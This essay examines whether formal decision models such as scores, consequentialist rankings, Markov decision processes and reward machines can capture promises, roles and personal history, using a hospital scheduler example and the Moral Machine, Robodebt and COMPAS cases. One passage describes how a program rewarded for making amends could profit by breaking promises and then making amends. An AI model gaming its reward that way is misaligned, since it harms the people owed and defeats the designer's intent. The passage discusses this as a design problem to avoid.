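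Nozick used this contrast to defend strong property rights and oppose redistribution, but we can accept the contrast without accepting his conclusions. Someone who supports high taxes can still think that a promise or a theft affects what people owe each other. The hospital's scheduler follows an end-state principle, because it would make the same choice regardless of what happened before today.

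Nozick also said that people should rectify past injustices, though he did not work out how. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued in 1992 that changed circumstances can sometimes cancel the claims these injustices create. Suppose several groups each have a waterhole, and one group unjustly forces its way into using another's. Then a drought dries up every waterhole except the one they invaded, and justice now requires its owners to share it with everyone, including the invaders. The example is a good objection to the idea that a historical claim lasts unchanged for ever. But the invaders may still owe an apology or compensation for what they did before the drought, so the example does not show that history is irrelevant.

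### Acts as parts of a story

In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre argued that we cannot understand what someone is doing without placing it in a story. A man digging in his garden may be getting exercise, preparing for winter or pleasing his wife. If he is pleasing his wife, the act belongs to the history of a marriage, and we need to know something about that marriage to understand it. MacIntyre concluded that people can decide what to do only if they know which stories they are part of.

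This affects the earlier question of what counts as an option. Operating on Ben might be a routine choice, or it might be the second time the surgeon has let Ana down. Both descriptions fit the same physical actions, but only the second shows that the surgeon has something to apologise for. MacIntyre also thought that people inherit debts from their families and countries. He criticised Americans who say they owe nothing for the effects of slavery because they never owned slaves.

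Galen Strawson, a British philosopher, replied in "Against Narrativity" (2004) that not everybody experiences life as a story, and that those who don't can still live well. Those who experience life as a story may also tell stories that flatter them. This criticism seems right against the claim that a good life has to be a single narrative. But the surgeon can remember that Ana's operation has already been cancelled once without seeing life as a story.

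### The impartialist reply

Impartialists hold that everyone's interests count equally. They can still accept that parents should favour their children, on the grounds that everyone is better off in a world where parents do.

Hare developed this reply in *Moral Thinking* (1981) by distinguishing two levels of moral thought. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles and loyalties learned growing up. At the critical level, they consider everyone's preferences equally to decide which principles and loyalties people should have and what to do when these conflict. Hare thought that if mothers tried to care equally for every child in the world, children would be worse looked after. Critical thinking therefore supports a mother's special concern for her own children.

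Hare could also explain regret. In one of his examples, a father has promised his children a picnic when an old friend arrives from Australia for the afternoon. Even if the father is right to break the promise, he will feel bad about it if he was brought up well. On Hare's account, this feeling comes from a useful habit and need not mean that he still owes the children anything. Williams objected that one person cannot easily think at both levels. Once a father has come to see his loyalty as a useful device, he may find it hard to go back to simply being loyal.

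Railton answers this worry by comparing two husbands. John looks after his wife Anne very well, and explains that people should help those they are especially well placed to help. Anne might reasonably be hurt by this explanation. Juan says that he loves his wife Linda and that doing things for her is almost a part of him. When a friend presses him about needier people, Juan adds that the world is better when people can have relationships like theirs.

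Both husbands may accept consequentialism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best consequences. Railton distinguishes this standard of rightness from a method for making decisions. John applies the standard directly to his marriage. Juan, a "sophisticated consequentialist", is committed to a life that does the most good but does not calculate at every step. He acts for Linda's sake, but would change how he lived if he came to think it morally indefensible. Railton compares him to a tennis player who wins more often by concentrating on the game than by worrying about the score.

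Railton concedes a lot in this reply. Suppose Juan and his wife Linda live in different cities and Linda is feeling low. Juan spends a fairly large sum on an extra trip to see her, knowing that the money would have done more good if he had given it to Oxfam to dig a well in a drought-stricken village. Railton says that Juan acted wrongly, even though he may have the best character available to him, since a less devoted Juan might become cynical and do less good overall. By "wrong" Railton means only that a better act was available, and he adds that Juan need not deserve blame. Scheffler could say instead that the trip was right because Linda is Juan's wife. Railton can use the marriage to explain why Juan should be the kind of man who goes, but not to show that this trip was right.

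Cocking and Oakley (1995) argue that the problem also affects Juan's devotion. Part of what matters in a friendship is what would lead someone to end it, and a sophisticated consequentialist would end it if it stopped being for the best. Railton's defence is that most real commitments have conditions. A wife might leave a husband who became cruel, and we do not conclude that she never loved him. This is a fair point, but the wife would leave because of something that had happened between them, whereas Juan might have to leave because strangers elsewhere needed him more.

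Some utilitarians would instead change what impartial concern involves. *The Alienation Objection* describes a "subsumption" strategy, on which caring about the general good consists of caring directly about each particular person. Juan could then be impartial while caring about Linda herself rather than an abstract total. This answers Anne's complaint about John's motives, but it gives Juan no more reason to help Linda than to help a stranger with the same needs.

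The hospital's scheduler compares totals every time, as John does, and a sophisticated consequentialist does not have to defend that method. But several of Railton's reasons for not calculating concern human weaknesses. People in an emergency have no time to think, and nervous people behave awkwardly when they wonder how to behave. A program has neither problem, so these reasons do not count against letting it calculate. The remaining reasons concern the people affected by the decision. They include the loss of trust after a broken promise, which Ross's opponents pointed to.

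## Can a formal model represent relationships, roles and history?

Suppose the hospital accepts that promises and professional roles affect what its surgeons ought to do, and asks a programmer to build them into the scheduler. The programmer then has to represent facts that connect two people, such as a surgeon and Ana, in a program that so far stores one number for each patient.

### Whose patient?

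Suppose Ana's surgeon has promised her the slot, and Ben's surgeon, a colleague, has promised it to him. If promises carry enough weight, each surgeon ought to favour their own patient. No single list of scores can give both results, because Ana's score would have to be both higher and lower than Ben's.

The programmer can solve this by letting the score depend on who is choosing. The score u(i, x) for surgeon i operating on patient x equals the patient's gain in health, plus 2 if surgeon i promised x the slot.

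| | Operate on Ana | Operate on Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Score for Ana's surgeon | 9 + 2 = 11 | 10 |
| Score for Ben's surgeon | 9 | 10 + 2 = 12 |

Both surgeons use the same formula but choose different patients, much as "my patient" refers to Ana when her surgeon says it and to Ben when his surgeon does. The programmer can add points for a role or a family tie by the same method, though a hospital would presumably give none to a surgeon's relatives.

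The formula only works once we specify who i is. If one scheduler allocates the slot for both surgeons, it has two rows and no rule for choosing between them. Adding the rows gives Ana 20 and Ben 22, so the two promises cancel out and Ben gets the slot because his need is greater. That may be sensible for a hospital that is responsible for both promises, but it represents the hospital's point of view rather than either surgeon's.

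### Consequentialising

Moral theories that give different people different aims are agent-relative, and those that give everyone the same aim are agent-neutral. Philosophers have asked whether every moral theory, including the agent-relative ones, can be restated as an instruction to maximise some value. They call this consequentialising. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, quotes James Dreier's method, which is to count every feature of an act that the theory treats as relevant as one of the act's consequences. If a theory forbids breaking promises, the restated theory counts a broken promise as a bad consequence. If the ban is absolute, a broken promise counts as worse than any loss of other goods.

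If the recipe worked for every theory, then "maximise the good" would be compatible with any moral view and would tell us nothing. Brown proves that it does not always work. He takes the outcome of an act to be the whole world that would result from it. He calls a theory consequentialist if there is exactly one complete ranking of possible worlds that always puts the right options, and only those, at the top of the available ones. A theory fits this definition exactly when it meets three conditions:

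1. Agent neutrality: if two people face the same options, the same options are right for both.
2. No dilemmas: every choice has at least one right option.
3. Dominance: if x is right and y is wrong in one choice, y is never right in any choice that includes x.

A duty to keep one's own promises violates agent neutrality, which requires ranking worlds in the same way for everybody. Suppose the surgeon can stop two colleagues from breaking promises only by breaking her promise to Ana. A program that minimises broken promises would break the promise to Ana, since that leaves one broken promise instead of two. Someone who thinks the surgeon should still keep her promise cannot express this with an agent-neutral ranking. Brown takes the structure of this case from Nozick, who held that we may not violate one person's rights even to prevent more violations by others.

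The table of scores suggests a reply, which is to rank combinations of a world and a person. Brown objects that too many rankings would then fit the theory. If we add 100 to both scores for Ben's surgeon, that surgeon still chooses Ben. Nobody chooses between being one surgeon and being the other, so the theory does not settle how the two rows compare. Brown concludes that agent-relative theories give each person a different thing to maximise, and that none of these is "the good". But Howard argues in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* that agent-neutral value is logically consistent with such duties. The programmer does not have to take sides, because the scheduler compares scores only within a row.

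Whether a ranking allows dilemmas depends partly on what "best" means. Suppose Ana and Ben will both die without the operation, and the two choices are not equally good, but neither is better. If a right option must be at least as good as every alternative, neither choice is right. If it only has to have no better alternative, both are right. Brown prefers the second definition. If I promise to show you one of the most impressive sights in Britain and take you to Salisbury Cathedral, you can complain if Stonehenge is more impressive, but not if the two cannot be compared.

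### When the other options matter

Brown's third condition, dominance, fails for theories that require an option to be good enough rather than best. In his example, an act is right if it produces at least 0.8 times the well-being of every alternative. A hospital might use a similar rule to leave its surgeons some discretion. If Ana would gain 9 and Ben 10, the minimum is 8 (0.8 × 10), so the surgeon may choose either. Then Cara, who would gain 12, joins the list. The minimum rises to 9.6, so the surgeon may still choose Ben but not Ana, even though neither patient's gain has changed.

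The economist Amartya Sen gave a more familiar example of a choice that depends on the menu. A dinner guest sees one apple left and politely takes nothing. If there had been two apples, the guest would have taken one. No fixed scores can produce both choices, because the first requires "nothing" to score higher than "an apple" and the second requires the reverse. Economists had often treated such a pair of choices as inconsistent. *Internal Consistency of Choice* (Sen, 1993) argued that we cannot tell whether choices are consistent without looking at the objectives, values or norms behind them. A surgeon might similarly give a cousin one of two free slots, but not the only remaining one.

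Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, add such a norm to a standard model of choice. They keep an ordinary ranking of options and add a list of the options that the norm forbids on each menu. The guest picks the highest-ranked option that isn't forbidden. If the list prohibits taking the apple when the menu is "one apple or nothing", a guest who always prefers an apple to nothing will make both of Sen's choices. The model allows almost any list of prohibitions, so it can represent the norm against taking the last apple but doesn't include a reason to follow it.

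Menus can also matter because of what people learn from them. In another of Sen's examples, a person accepts an acquaintance's offer of tea, but stays at home when the offer is tea or cocaine. The guest learns something about the host from the extra option, whereas the guest in the apple case learns nothing new. In the tea case, a programmer should describe the outcome more fully, as "tea at a house where people take cocaine", and may not need a prohibition.

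Sen (1997) pointed out in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* that people may also care how a choice came about and who made it. Ana's surgeon might be glad if Ana gave her slot to Ben but sorry to take it from her, although Ben has the same operation either way. A program that scores only the final allocation cannot represent this difference.

### Letting context decide what counts

Dietrich and List (2017) offer a more general method in *What Matters and How it Matters*. They represent a moral theory by a relevance function, which picks out the properties that matter in each context, and a weighing relation, which ranks sets of properties. An option is right if its set of relevant properties ranks at least as high as every alternative's.

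The context can include the person choosing, the menu and the past. An option has some properties in every context, such as giving a patient 9 units of health, while others depend on both the option and the context. Operating on Ben breaks the chooser's promise if the chooser is Ana's surgeon, but not if the chooser is a colleague who promised her nothing. Politeness also depends on both, since it is not intrinsic to a biscuit, as the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz remarks in discussing this framework.

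Cullity's example of a soldier whose brother would profit if the soldier seized a rival tradesman's van fits this scheme well. The relevance function can include the brother's profit when the soldier is off duty and exclude it when he is acting under orders, so that his role makes the profit irrelevant rather than outweighed.

Dietrich and List apply their method to a case from Bernard Williams. An army captain is about to kill ten innocent people but will spare nine of them if Jim, a visitor, kills one himself. If the number of deaths is the only relevant property, Jim should accept. An alternative theory adds a second property, whether the person choosing does the killing, and ranks every option with that property below every option without it. Jim should then refuse. The same theory forbids the captain from killing the ten, because he would be doing the killing himself.

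They also discuss a case based on the work of Larry Temkin, a philosopher who doubts that "better than" always forms a consistent order. Suppose we can cure one young person of a terminal illness, save 10,000 people from a considerable impairment, or save several billion from a very slight one. The total benefits are 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 units, respectively. It may seem right to help the 10,000 rather than the one, and the billions rather than the 10,000, but also the one rather than the billions. These judgements form a circle, so no fixed scores for the three options will fit them all.

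Dietrich and List fit all three judgements by adding a property they call disrespect. An option is disrespectful if choosing it over some available alternative would make somebody lose far more than anyone would lose from the opposite choice. Here, only helping the billions is disrespectful, and only when curing the dying person is also possible. The circle disappears if every disrespectful option ranks below every other option and total benefit decides the rest. The ranking of properties is consistent, and the judgements only seemed circular because an option can gain or lose a property when the available options change.

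We cannot tell from a theory's verdicts whether the context changes which properties matter. Dietrich and List prove that any theory they can represent has a counterpart with the same verdicts and a fixed list of relevant properties. For example, we can say that the brother's profit matters only off duty, or that "profit to the brother of someone who is off duty" always matters. A programmer can use either version, though the first is closer to how most people would explain it.

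### A promise missing from the state

So far we have assumed that the program knows about the promise when it makes its choice. Many systems that make repeated decisions use a Markov decision process, a model with a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state and a reward for each step. The model has the Markov property if the present state holds everything about the past that matters for what comes next. In symbols, with s for states, a for actions and t for time:

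P(next state | sₜ, aₜ) = P(next state | s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ)

The scheduler's state is just the pair of health gains, (9, 10). Suppose that in one history the surgeon promised Ana the slot last week, and in another nobody promised her anything. Both histories lead to the state (9, 10), so a rule defined on states must treat them alike. If Ana should get the slot when she has a promise and Ben should get it otherwise, every such rule is wrong in one of the two cases. Choosing at random does not help, because Ana's chance of getting the slot would be the same in both.

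The model may still satisfy the Markov property. A promise made in a corridor probably won't affect how either patient's illness develops, so including it would not improve the forecast of next week's health gains. A designer who tests the state only by how well it predicts will find nothing missing, even though treating the patients rightly may depend on events with no further medical effects.

Adding one bit to the state fixes the problem. Let b be 1 if a promise to Ana is in force and 0 if it is not, and let Ana's score be 9 + 2b. Ana then scores 11 against Ben's 10 in the state (9, 10, 1), and 9 in the state (9, 10, 0). The new state can also satisfy the Markov property, since tomorrow's b depends only on today's b and on whether the surgeon makes a promise or Ana releases the surgeon from one. A Markov decision process can therefore represent the promise, but the original state could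 not because whoever chose it left the promise out.

### How much to remember

A designer might want to store everything that has happened, in case it turns out to matter. Storing one history is easy, but the designer needs a rule that gives the right answer for every possible history, and almost none of them will occur in the data. With 3 states and 2 actions, there are 6 possible combinations at each step, so ten steps can produce 6¹⁰ = 60,466,176 histories, and twenty can produce about 3.7 quadrillion. For this reason, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, doubt that it is reasonable to learn a reward that can depend on the whole history. Adding the single bit for Ana's promise only increases the number of states from 3 to 6, however many steps there are.

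A reward machine, which Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed in 2018, is a compromise between remembering nothing and remembering everything. It has a finite number of memory states, rules for moving between them when certain events happen, and a reward for each move. A small one could keep track of the promise to Ana:

| Memory state | Event | Next memory state |
|---|---|---|
| No promise | The surgeon promises Ana the slot | Promise in force |
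| Promise in force | Ana releases the surgeon | No promise |
| Promise in force | The surgeon operates on Ana | No promise |
| Promise in force | The slot goes to Ben | Amends due |
| Amends due | The surgeon explains and Ana gets the next slot | No promise |

If Ben gets the slot, the machine ends in "amends due" when the promise was in force and in "no promise" when Ana had cancelled it. It does not record the date of the promise, the surgeon's exact words or anything else that has no event in the table. If the table has no event for a threat, the machine treats a forced promise like any other.

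Rewarding amends can encourage broken promises. Suppose the machine subtracts 2 points when the surgeon breaks a promise and adds 3 when the surgeon makes amends. A program that maximises the total would gain a point each time by breaking a promise and then making amends. The designer can avoid this by replacing the reward for amends with a penalty of one point for every week in which the surgeon still owes Ana something. Prompt amends then reduce the total penalty for breaking a promise but never turn it into a net gain.

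A critic would be right to say that no finite machine can keep an unlimited count. A machine with ten memory states can tell at most ten totals apart, so it cannot keep an exact count of how often the hospital has passed over Ana if that number has no upper limit. A hospital could still reasonably treat every total above nine as an emergency.

### Tasks that no reward expresses

Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who can instruct a learning agent, Bob, only by choosing his rewards. Alice may have in mind a set of acceptable policies, where a policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. She may instead want to rank policies, or the sequences of states and actions that Bob could go through. Abel and colleagues prove that each of these kinds of task includes cases that no Markov reward can express.

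In one of their examples, Bob must choose each of two actions in exactly one of two states. The hospital version of this is taking turns. There is one slot on Monday and one on Tuesday, and either order is acceptable as long as Ana and Ben get one each. The state contains only the day. Let mA and mB be the rewards for giving Monday's slot to Ana or to Ben, and let tA and tB be the rewards for Tuesday. The totals are:

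- Ana then Ben: mA + tB
- Ben then Ana: mB + tA
- Ana twice: mA + tA
- Ben twice: mB + tB

The scores of the two fair schedules add up to mA + mB + tA + tB, and so do the scores of the two unfair ones, so no choice of numbers lets Alice score both fair schedules above both unfair ones. She could reward "Ana then Ben" alone, but she cannot express the rule that either order is acceptable.

These failures also occur in randomly generated examples. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies at a time for small environments, most of which had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible, and the share of expressible sets fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also provide an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or establishes that none exists. A hospital could run this check in advance if it had a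 complete model of its environment. It might have to repeat the check for a different environment, because a task can be expressible in each of two environments without any single reward working in both.

The proof assumes one reward number and a fixed set of states. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes that these states are the ones already known to be enough for predicting what happens next, which is how the scheduler lost Ana's promise. If Tuesday's state records who had Monday's slot, Alice can reward giving Tuesday's slot to the other patient. She could also keep the state as it is and use two rewards, one counting Ana's slots and the other counting Ben's. If she requires at least one of each, both fair schedules pass and both unfair ones fail. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of policies of the kind Abel and colleagues studied,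 some reward with several dimensions can pick out that set.

More memory does not help with another of their examples, in which two policies differ only in a state that Bob never reaches and so earn exactly the same reward. Cocking and Oakley's objection to Juan's devotion depends on this kind of difference. If Juan's reward is based only on what he does, a husband who would never leave Linda earns the same reward as one who would leave her in circumstances that never arise. A designer can get round this by starting some training runs in the unreached state, but only for situations that somebody has thought of.

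### Does a model that fits everything explain anything?

These repairs may seem too easy. Dietrich and List show that any set of verdicts can fit a ranking if we describe each option so fully that it never occurs twice. "Operating on Ben" becomes "operating on Ben in exactly this context", and we rank the right option above the wrong one in every context. This works for any moral theory, including absurd ones, because the ranking only restates the theory's verdicts. If Ana asked why Ben had her slot, the answer would be that giving it to him in this situation ranked above giving it to her.

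Brown describes a related worry about consequentialising. If I hire you to paint my red house blue and you build a blue replica next door, you haven't done the job. Similarly, a ranking that agrees with Ross about every promise may be a different theory with the same verdicts. Brown answers on behalf of consequentialists by defining "the good" as whatever we ought to maximise, so a theory with such a ranking already has a good in this sense. This definition takes "good" far from its ordinary meaning, but it doesn't make consequentialism empty, because his proof shows that some theories have no such ranking.

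Dietrich and List reply to the charge of triviality by limiting which properties a model may use. If "being this option in this context" is not allowed, some theories will fit the model and others will not, so a good fit is informative. Their mathematics does not supply the list of allowed properties, so someone has to give an ordinary moral argument for including promise-breaking and excluding a patient's surname.

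A programmer can also test a model on cases that nobody used to build it. A table with a separate verdict for each of the 60 million ten-step histories could be right about all of them and still have no verdict for a history with an eleventh step. The reward machine for Ana's promise covers histories of any length because it tracks only the few events that change what the surgeon owes her. Its verdict on a new case can be wrong, so new cases test whether it represents promises correctly.

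Two programs may still give the same verdict on every patient in the hospital for different reasons. One might add points for the promise itself, and the other for the trust that breaking it would destroy. They would give different verdicts on Ross's promise between two men dying alone, where nobody else's trust is at stake. If two theories gave the same verdict in every possible case, Dreier would think the choice between them mattered little. Dietrich and List answer that anyone who cares why an act is right should still want to know which theory is true, even though further verdicts could not settle the question.

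## What have real decision systems left out, and what followed?

A programmer can record a promise in the hospital's scheduler with one extra bit, but someone has to think the promise worth recording. Builders of real systems often leave such facts out, sometimes to save money and sometimes because they think the facts shouldn't count. Three well-documented cases are an online experiment about driverless cars, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare payments, and a risk score that some American judges read before sentencing.

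### The Moral Machine

In June 2016 a team at the MIT Media Lab opened a website called the Moral Machine, which showed visitors a driverless car whose brakes had failed. The car could stay on course or swerve. Either way it would kill one group of up to five characters and spare another, and the visitor clicked on the outcome they preferred. Each session had 13 such cases. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues reported 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories in *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018).

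The cases varied nine factors. Six described the characters: whether they were humans or pets, how many there were, and their age, sex, physical fitness and social status. The other three were whether they were crossing legally, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car had to swerve to spare them. The team estimated how much each factor changed a character's chance of being spared, averaged over everything else in the scene. Visitors were 49 percentage points more likely to spare the young than the old. They also strongly preferred saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer.

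An average like this can hide the shifts that particularists care about. If some fact raised a character's chance of survival by 60 percentage points in half the cases and lowered it by 20 in the other half, its average effect would be a rise of 20. Readers could find this difference in the team's published data, but only for facts that the team had varied.

"The Moral Machine experiment" did not vary personal ties. Its 20 characters included a male doctor, a homeless person, a criminal and a baby in a pushchair. Participants could not know whether the doctor was treating one of the other pedestrians, or what the criminal had done. To generate some of the cases, Awad and colleagues put doctors in a group of high "social value", together with executives and pregnant women. Being a doctor therefore counted as a mark of status, and a doctor's duties played no part. The researchers explained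 that the term referred only to how people commonly see these groups, and that they did not endorse valuing some humans above others.

The only relationship in the design was between a character and the car. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that they never made a character the visitor's spouse or relative, and say their earlier work had found no strong effect from doing so. They omitted such ties but could easily have included them. Their nine factors produce 25,594,686 possible cases, and a yes-or-no factor for whether one of the pedestrians is the car owner's child would double that to about 51 million, which the same software could sample in the same way.

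The experiment also did not account for moral remainder. After each choice, the site paused briefly and showed a distracting animation so that visitors could clear their minds before the next case. This was sensible in an experiment, but it meant nobody recorded what visitors thought the car's owner or maker might owe the families of the dead.

### What the critics said

The Moral Machine resembles the trolley problem, a family of thought experiments. In one, a bystander can divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. Nassim JafariNaimi, a design scholar, argued in 2018 that this comparison reduces ethics to numbers. *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (Nyholm, 2023) reports her argument that real ethical situations are deeply uncertain, that our own place in them matters greatly, and that our actions have consequences well beyond the immediate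 outcome. A principle that seems to solve the Moral Machine's cases may therefore fail on a real road.

JafariNaimi's point about our place in a situation gets some support from the researchers she criticised. Nyholm notes that the same laboratory found that people want their own cars to protect the passengers but want other people's cars to minimise total harm. She is also right that the website left out uncertainty, since every death on it was certain. But a designer can replace certain deaths with probabilities, so this omission does not show a limit on what formal systems can express. JafariNaimi also says that ethical situations have an "organic character". If she means that no fixed list of facts and options could ever be adequate, she needs a further argument.

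*Why the moral machine is a monster* (2019) raises a different objection, that the trolley problem invites us to work out what one driver should do and then make that the rule for every car. A manufacturer that programs a million cars to swerve towards old men changes what it is like for every old man to cross a road, whereas a driver who swerves towards one makes a single terrible choice. Georgia Tech's *Ethics in Tech* quotes Nassim Parvin, a professor of digital media there, asking whether we want to live in a city where anyone can become "the target of a killing algorithm". She would also consider public transport and streets where children can play, which visitors to the Moral Machine website could not choose.

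The philosopher John Harris was harsher. In *The Immoral Machine* (2019) he accuses Awad's team of "breathtakingly reckless assumptions" about what cars can do and about morality and law. On his reading, the team wanted to find out what the public prefers and treat that as permission to program cars to spare some people and condemn others. Nyholm explains that Harris would leave such matters to slow legal and moral deliberation instead of quick reactions to cartoons, and that he objects to letting a car in effect "punish" anyone. This last objection is about the authority to punish, which a court has and a car would lack even if it identified the guilty pedestrian every time. It is close to the idea that people have a right to a human decision.

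Awad and colleagues described a more modest purpose. They wanted to start a worldwide conversation and to measure what the public expects, because people who dislike how driverless cars behave may refuse to use them. They told policymakers not to treat the results as decisive, partly because visitors chose to take part and were not a representative sample. But they also hoped to make sure that machines "unerringly follow these moral preferences" once a community has settled on them, so they did hold the ambition that Harris attacked. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, identifies a related misuse. He argues that engineers who test a decision algorithm by checking its answers to moral dilemmas misunderstand what philosophers designed the dilemmas to do. The study by Awad and colleagues is easier to defend as a survey of opinion than as a test for driverless cars.

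### Robodebt

From 2015, the Australian government ran an automated scheme, commonly called Robodebt, to find people who had been overpaid welfare. Unlike the Moral Machine, which never controlled a car, Robodebt sent demands for money to hundreds of thousands of people. Its computers compared the earnings people had reported each fortnight with the tax office's record of their income for the year. If the two did not match and the person supplied no further evidence, the system spread the tax office's figure evenly over the fortnights and treated the result as the person's earnings in each one.

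Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first 13 fortnights of the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13.

| | Fortnights 1–13 | Fortnights 14–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |

The person correctly reports earning nothing while on benefits, but the average makes it look as though they hid A$1,000 every fortnight. If a simplified benefit of A$500 a fortnight falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150, an income of A$1,000 would reduce it by A$425. Over 13 fortnights, the system would calculate an overpayment of A$5,525 when the true overpayment is zero.

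Someone who earned a steady A$1,000 all year has the same average, so any calculation that starts from the average gives the same result for both people. The missing information existed, since claimants had reported their earnings every fortnight and employers had issued payslips. Robodebt is therefore a clear case of omission. A system with the same benefit rules would have worked if officials had given it each fortnight's income. A human clerk who divided by 26 would have made the same mistake, so the scheme provides little evidence for the other two charges.

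The government left claimants to correct the error, sometimes by finding payslips several years old. Early letters did not include the number of the scheme's helpline. *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, by the philosopher Trystan Goetze on the Blog of the APA, explains that a computer can process only the kinds of data its designers equipped it to receive, and that a person who objects to its decision cannot ask it for reasons or hold it to account. Goetze thinks the people who build and run such systems should explain their decisions, apologise for mistakes and put them right.

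Australian law based each fortnight's benefit on what a person earned in that fortnight. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging income did not comply with this law, but the scheme went ahead. In November 2019 the Federal Court declared one claimant's debt invalid, with the government's consent. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved a class-action settlement in 2021, he found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. The government agreed to refund the money, cancel the remaining debts and pay A$112 million in compensation, including legal costs.

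A Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former Chief Justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023. She called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and found that it had made many people feel like criminals. She also described how officials and ministers had started and defended the scheme without a sound legal basis. Lawyers for the claimants used evidence from the commission to seek more compensation. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, plus up to A$13.5 million in legal costs and up to A$60 million to administer the payments, subject to the Federal Court's approval.

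These payments are not moral remainder, because the government had no justification for claiming the money. But the difference between a loss and a debt is still useful here. Refunding the A$751 million returned what people had paid, but the government also owed them something for the fear and shame of being falsely accused.

### COMPAS and the life behind the score

A system can use far more information than Robodebt did and still be a poor guide to what someone deserves. The American company Northpointe developed COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to offend again. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published a COMPAS questionnaire with 137 items, including whether a parent had ever gone to prison, how many of the defendant's friends took illegal drugs, and how often the defendant had got into fights at school. The questionnaire covers relationships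 and a good deal of personal history, but only because they may help to predict crime.

The COMPAS violence score, as outlined by its developer Northpointe, adds five measures, each multiplied by a fixed weight: the defendant's age, age at first arrest, history of violence, history of breaking official conditions, and education and work. If two defendants were first arrested at 15, one for stealing food for younger siblings and the other for robbing a classmate for fun, their ages at first arrest contribute equally to their scores. A long questionnaire also doesn't guarantee better forecasts. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found in 2018 that a defendant's age and number of previous convictions alone predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS did.

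Sentencing also depends on how much the defendant is to blame, which COMPAS was never meant to measure. A judge may blame a 19-year-old less than a 40-year-old for the same crime, because 19-year-olds are more impulsive and have had less time to learn. But that impulsiveness also makes the 19-year-old more likely to offend again. A violent childhood can also reduce blame and increase risk. No single number can rank the 19-year-old above the 40-year-old for risk and below for blame, whatever weights the company chooses. This expressive limit is narrow, since a program could produce two numbers, but somebody would then have to decide how much each should affect the sentence.

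The Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the use of COMPAS in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors had linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales, and the trial judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that a score based on group data denied him an individualised sentence, and that he could not check its accuracy because the company kept its method secret.

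The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis. It allowed judges to consider the scores alongside other evidence, but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required a written warning that COMPAS can identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual. In 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The ruling leaves the judge to account for everything the score leaves out, and a written warning is weak protection against a judge who relies too much on the score.

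In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that imposed a death sentence for every first-degree murder. James Woodson had waited in a car as a lookout during a robbery in which another man shot a shop cashier. He said that one of the robbers had hit him and threatened to kill him if he didn't come along. Once the jury convicted him, the law did not allow the threat to affect his sentence. The court's leading opinion objected that such a law treats people as "members of a faceless, undifferentiated mass". It required courts to consider each offender's character and record and the circumstances of the crime before imposing a death sentence.

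Two years later, in *Lockett v. Ohio*, the leading opinion held that a defendant facing death may offer almost any fact about their life or crime as a reason for mercy. A questionnaire cannot allow this, because its designers choose the questions before they meet the defendant. If none of the questions concerns threats, Woodson has nowhere to mention that he was threatened. Not every formal system has this limit, since language models can at least take in whatever a defendant writes. *Woodson*'s leading opinion also described individualised sentencing in non-capital cases as good policy rather than a constitutional requirement, so Loomis could not simply rely on its conclusion.

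### Leaving things out on purpose

North Carolina passed its rigid law in response to *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), in which the Supreme Court had rejected death sentences from juries with so much freedom that the results seemed arbitrary. The state responded by taking that freedom away. The court in *Woodson* thought this was the wrong remedy, but the problem was real. In 1974, researchers gave 50 federal judges in and around New York the same case files. For one extortion case, the proposed sentences ranged from three to twenty years in prison, though each judge could say that they had considered the whole person.

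Leaving facts out can also prevent favouritism. If a hospital manager's sister is on the waiting list, the manager has a good reason to help her, but patients have good reason to want a procedure that ignores that reason. The manager's role excludes the relationship from this decision, much as the soldier's role excluded his brother's profit, but it doesn't require the manager to care less about her.

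In Goetze's example of a bank loan, a student who talks to a financial adviser may get a special offer that an automated form has no question about, but the same adviser may be less willing to lend to people of colour. Automation does not necessarily remove that bias, because a system trained on past decisions can learn it. Hiding candidates' identities can fail too. In a French experiment that Luc Behaghel, Bruno Crépon and Thomas Le Barbanchon reported in 2015, employers became less likely to interview minority candidates when they received anonymous CVs. The employers had volunteered, so they may have been unusually fair already. The economists also suggest that employers who could see a candidate's background had made allowances for weak points in the CV. If so, the background was what Dancy calls an attenuator, and the anonymous CVs removed it.

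Many people want driverless cars to ignore personal facts. A German ethics commission proposed in 2017 that cars should not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, which conflicts with the strong preference for the young among visitors to the Moral Machine website. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that the website created the apparent preference for unequal treatment by forcing people to choose between two groups. When they let people choose equal treatment, most did. Awad and colleagues had also given visitors sliders to set how much each factor should matter, but did not analyse the answers in their article. If Bigman and Gray are right, a car that cannot tell a doctor from a homeless person lacks information that most people want it to ignore.

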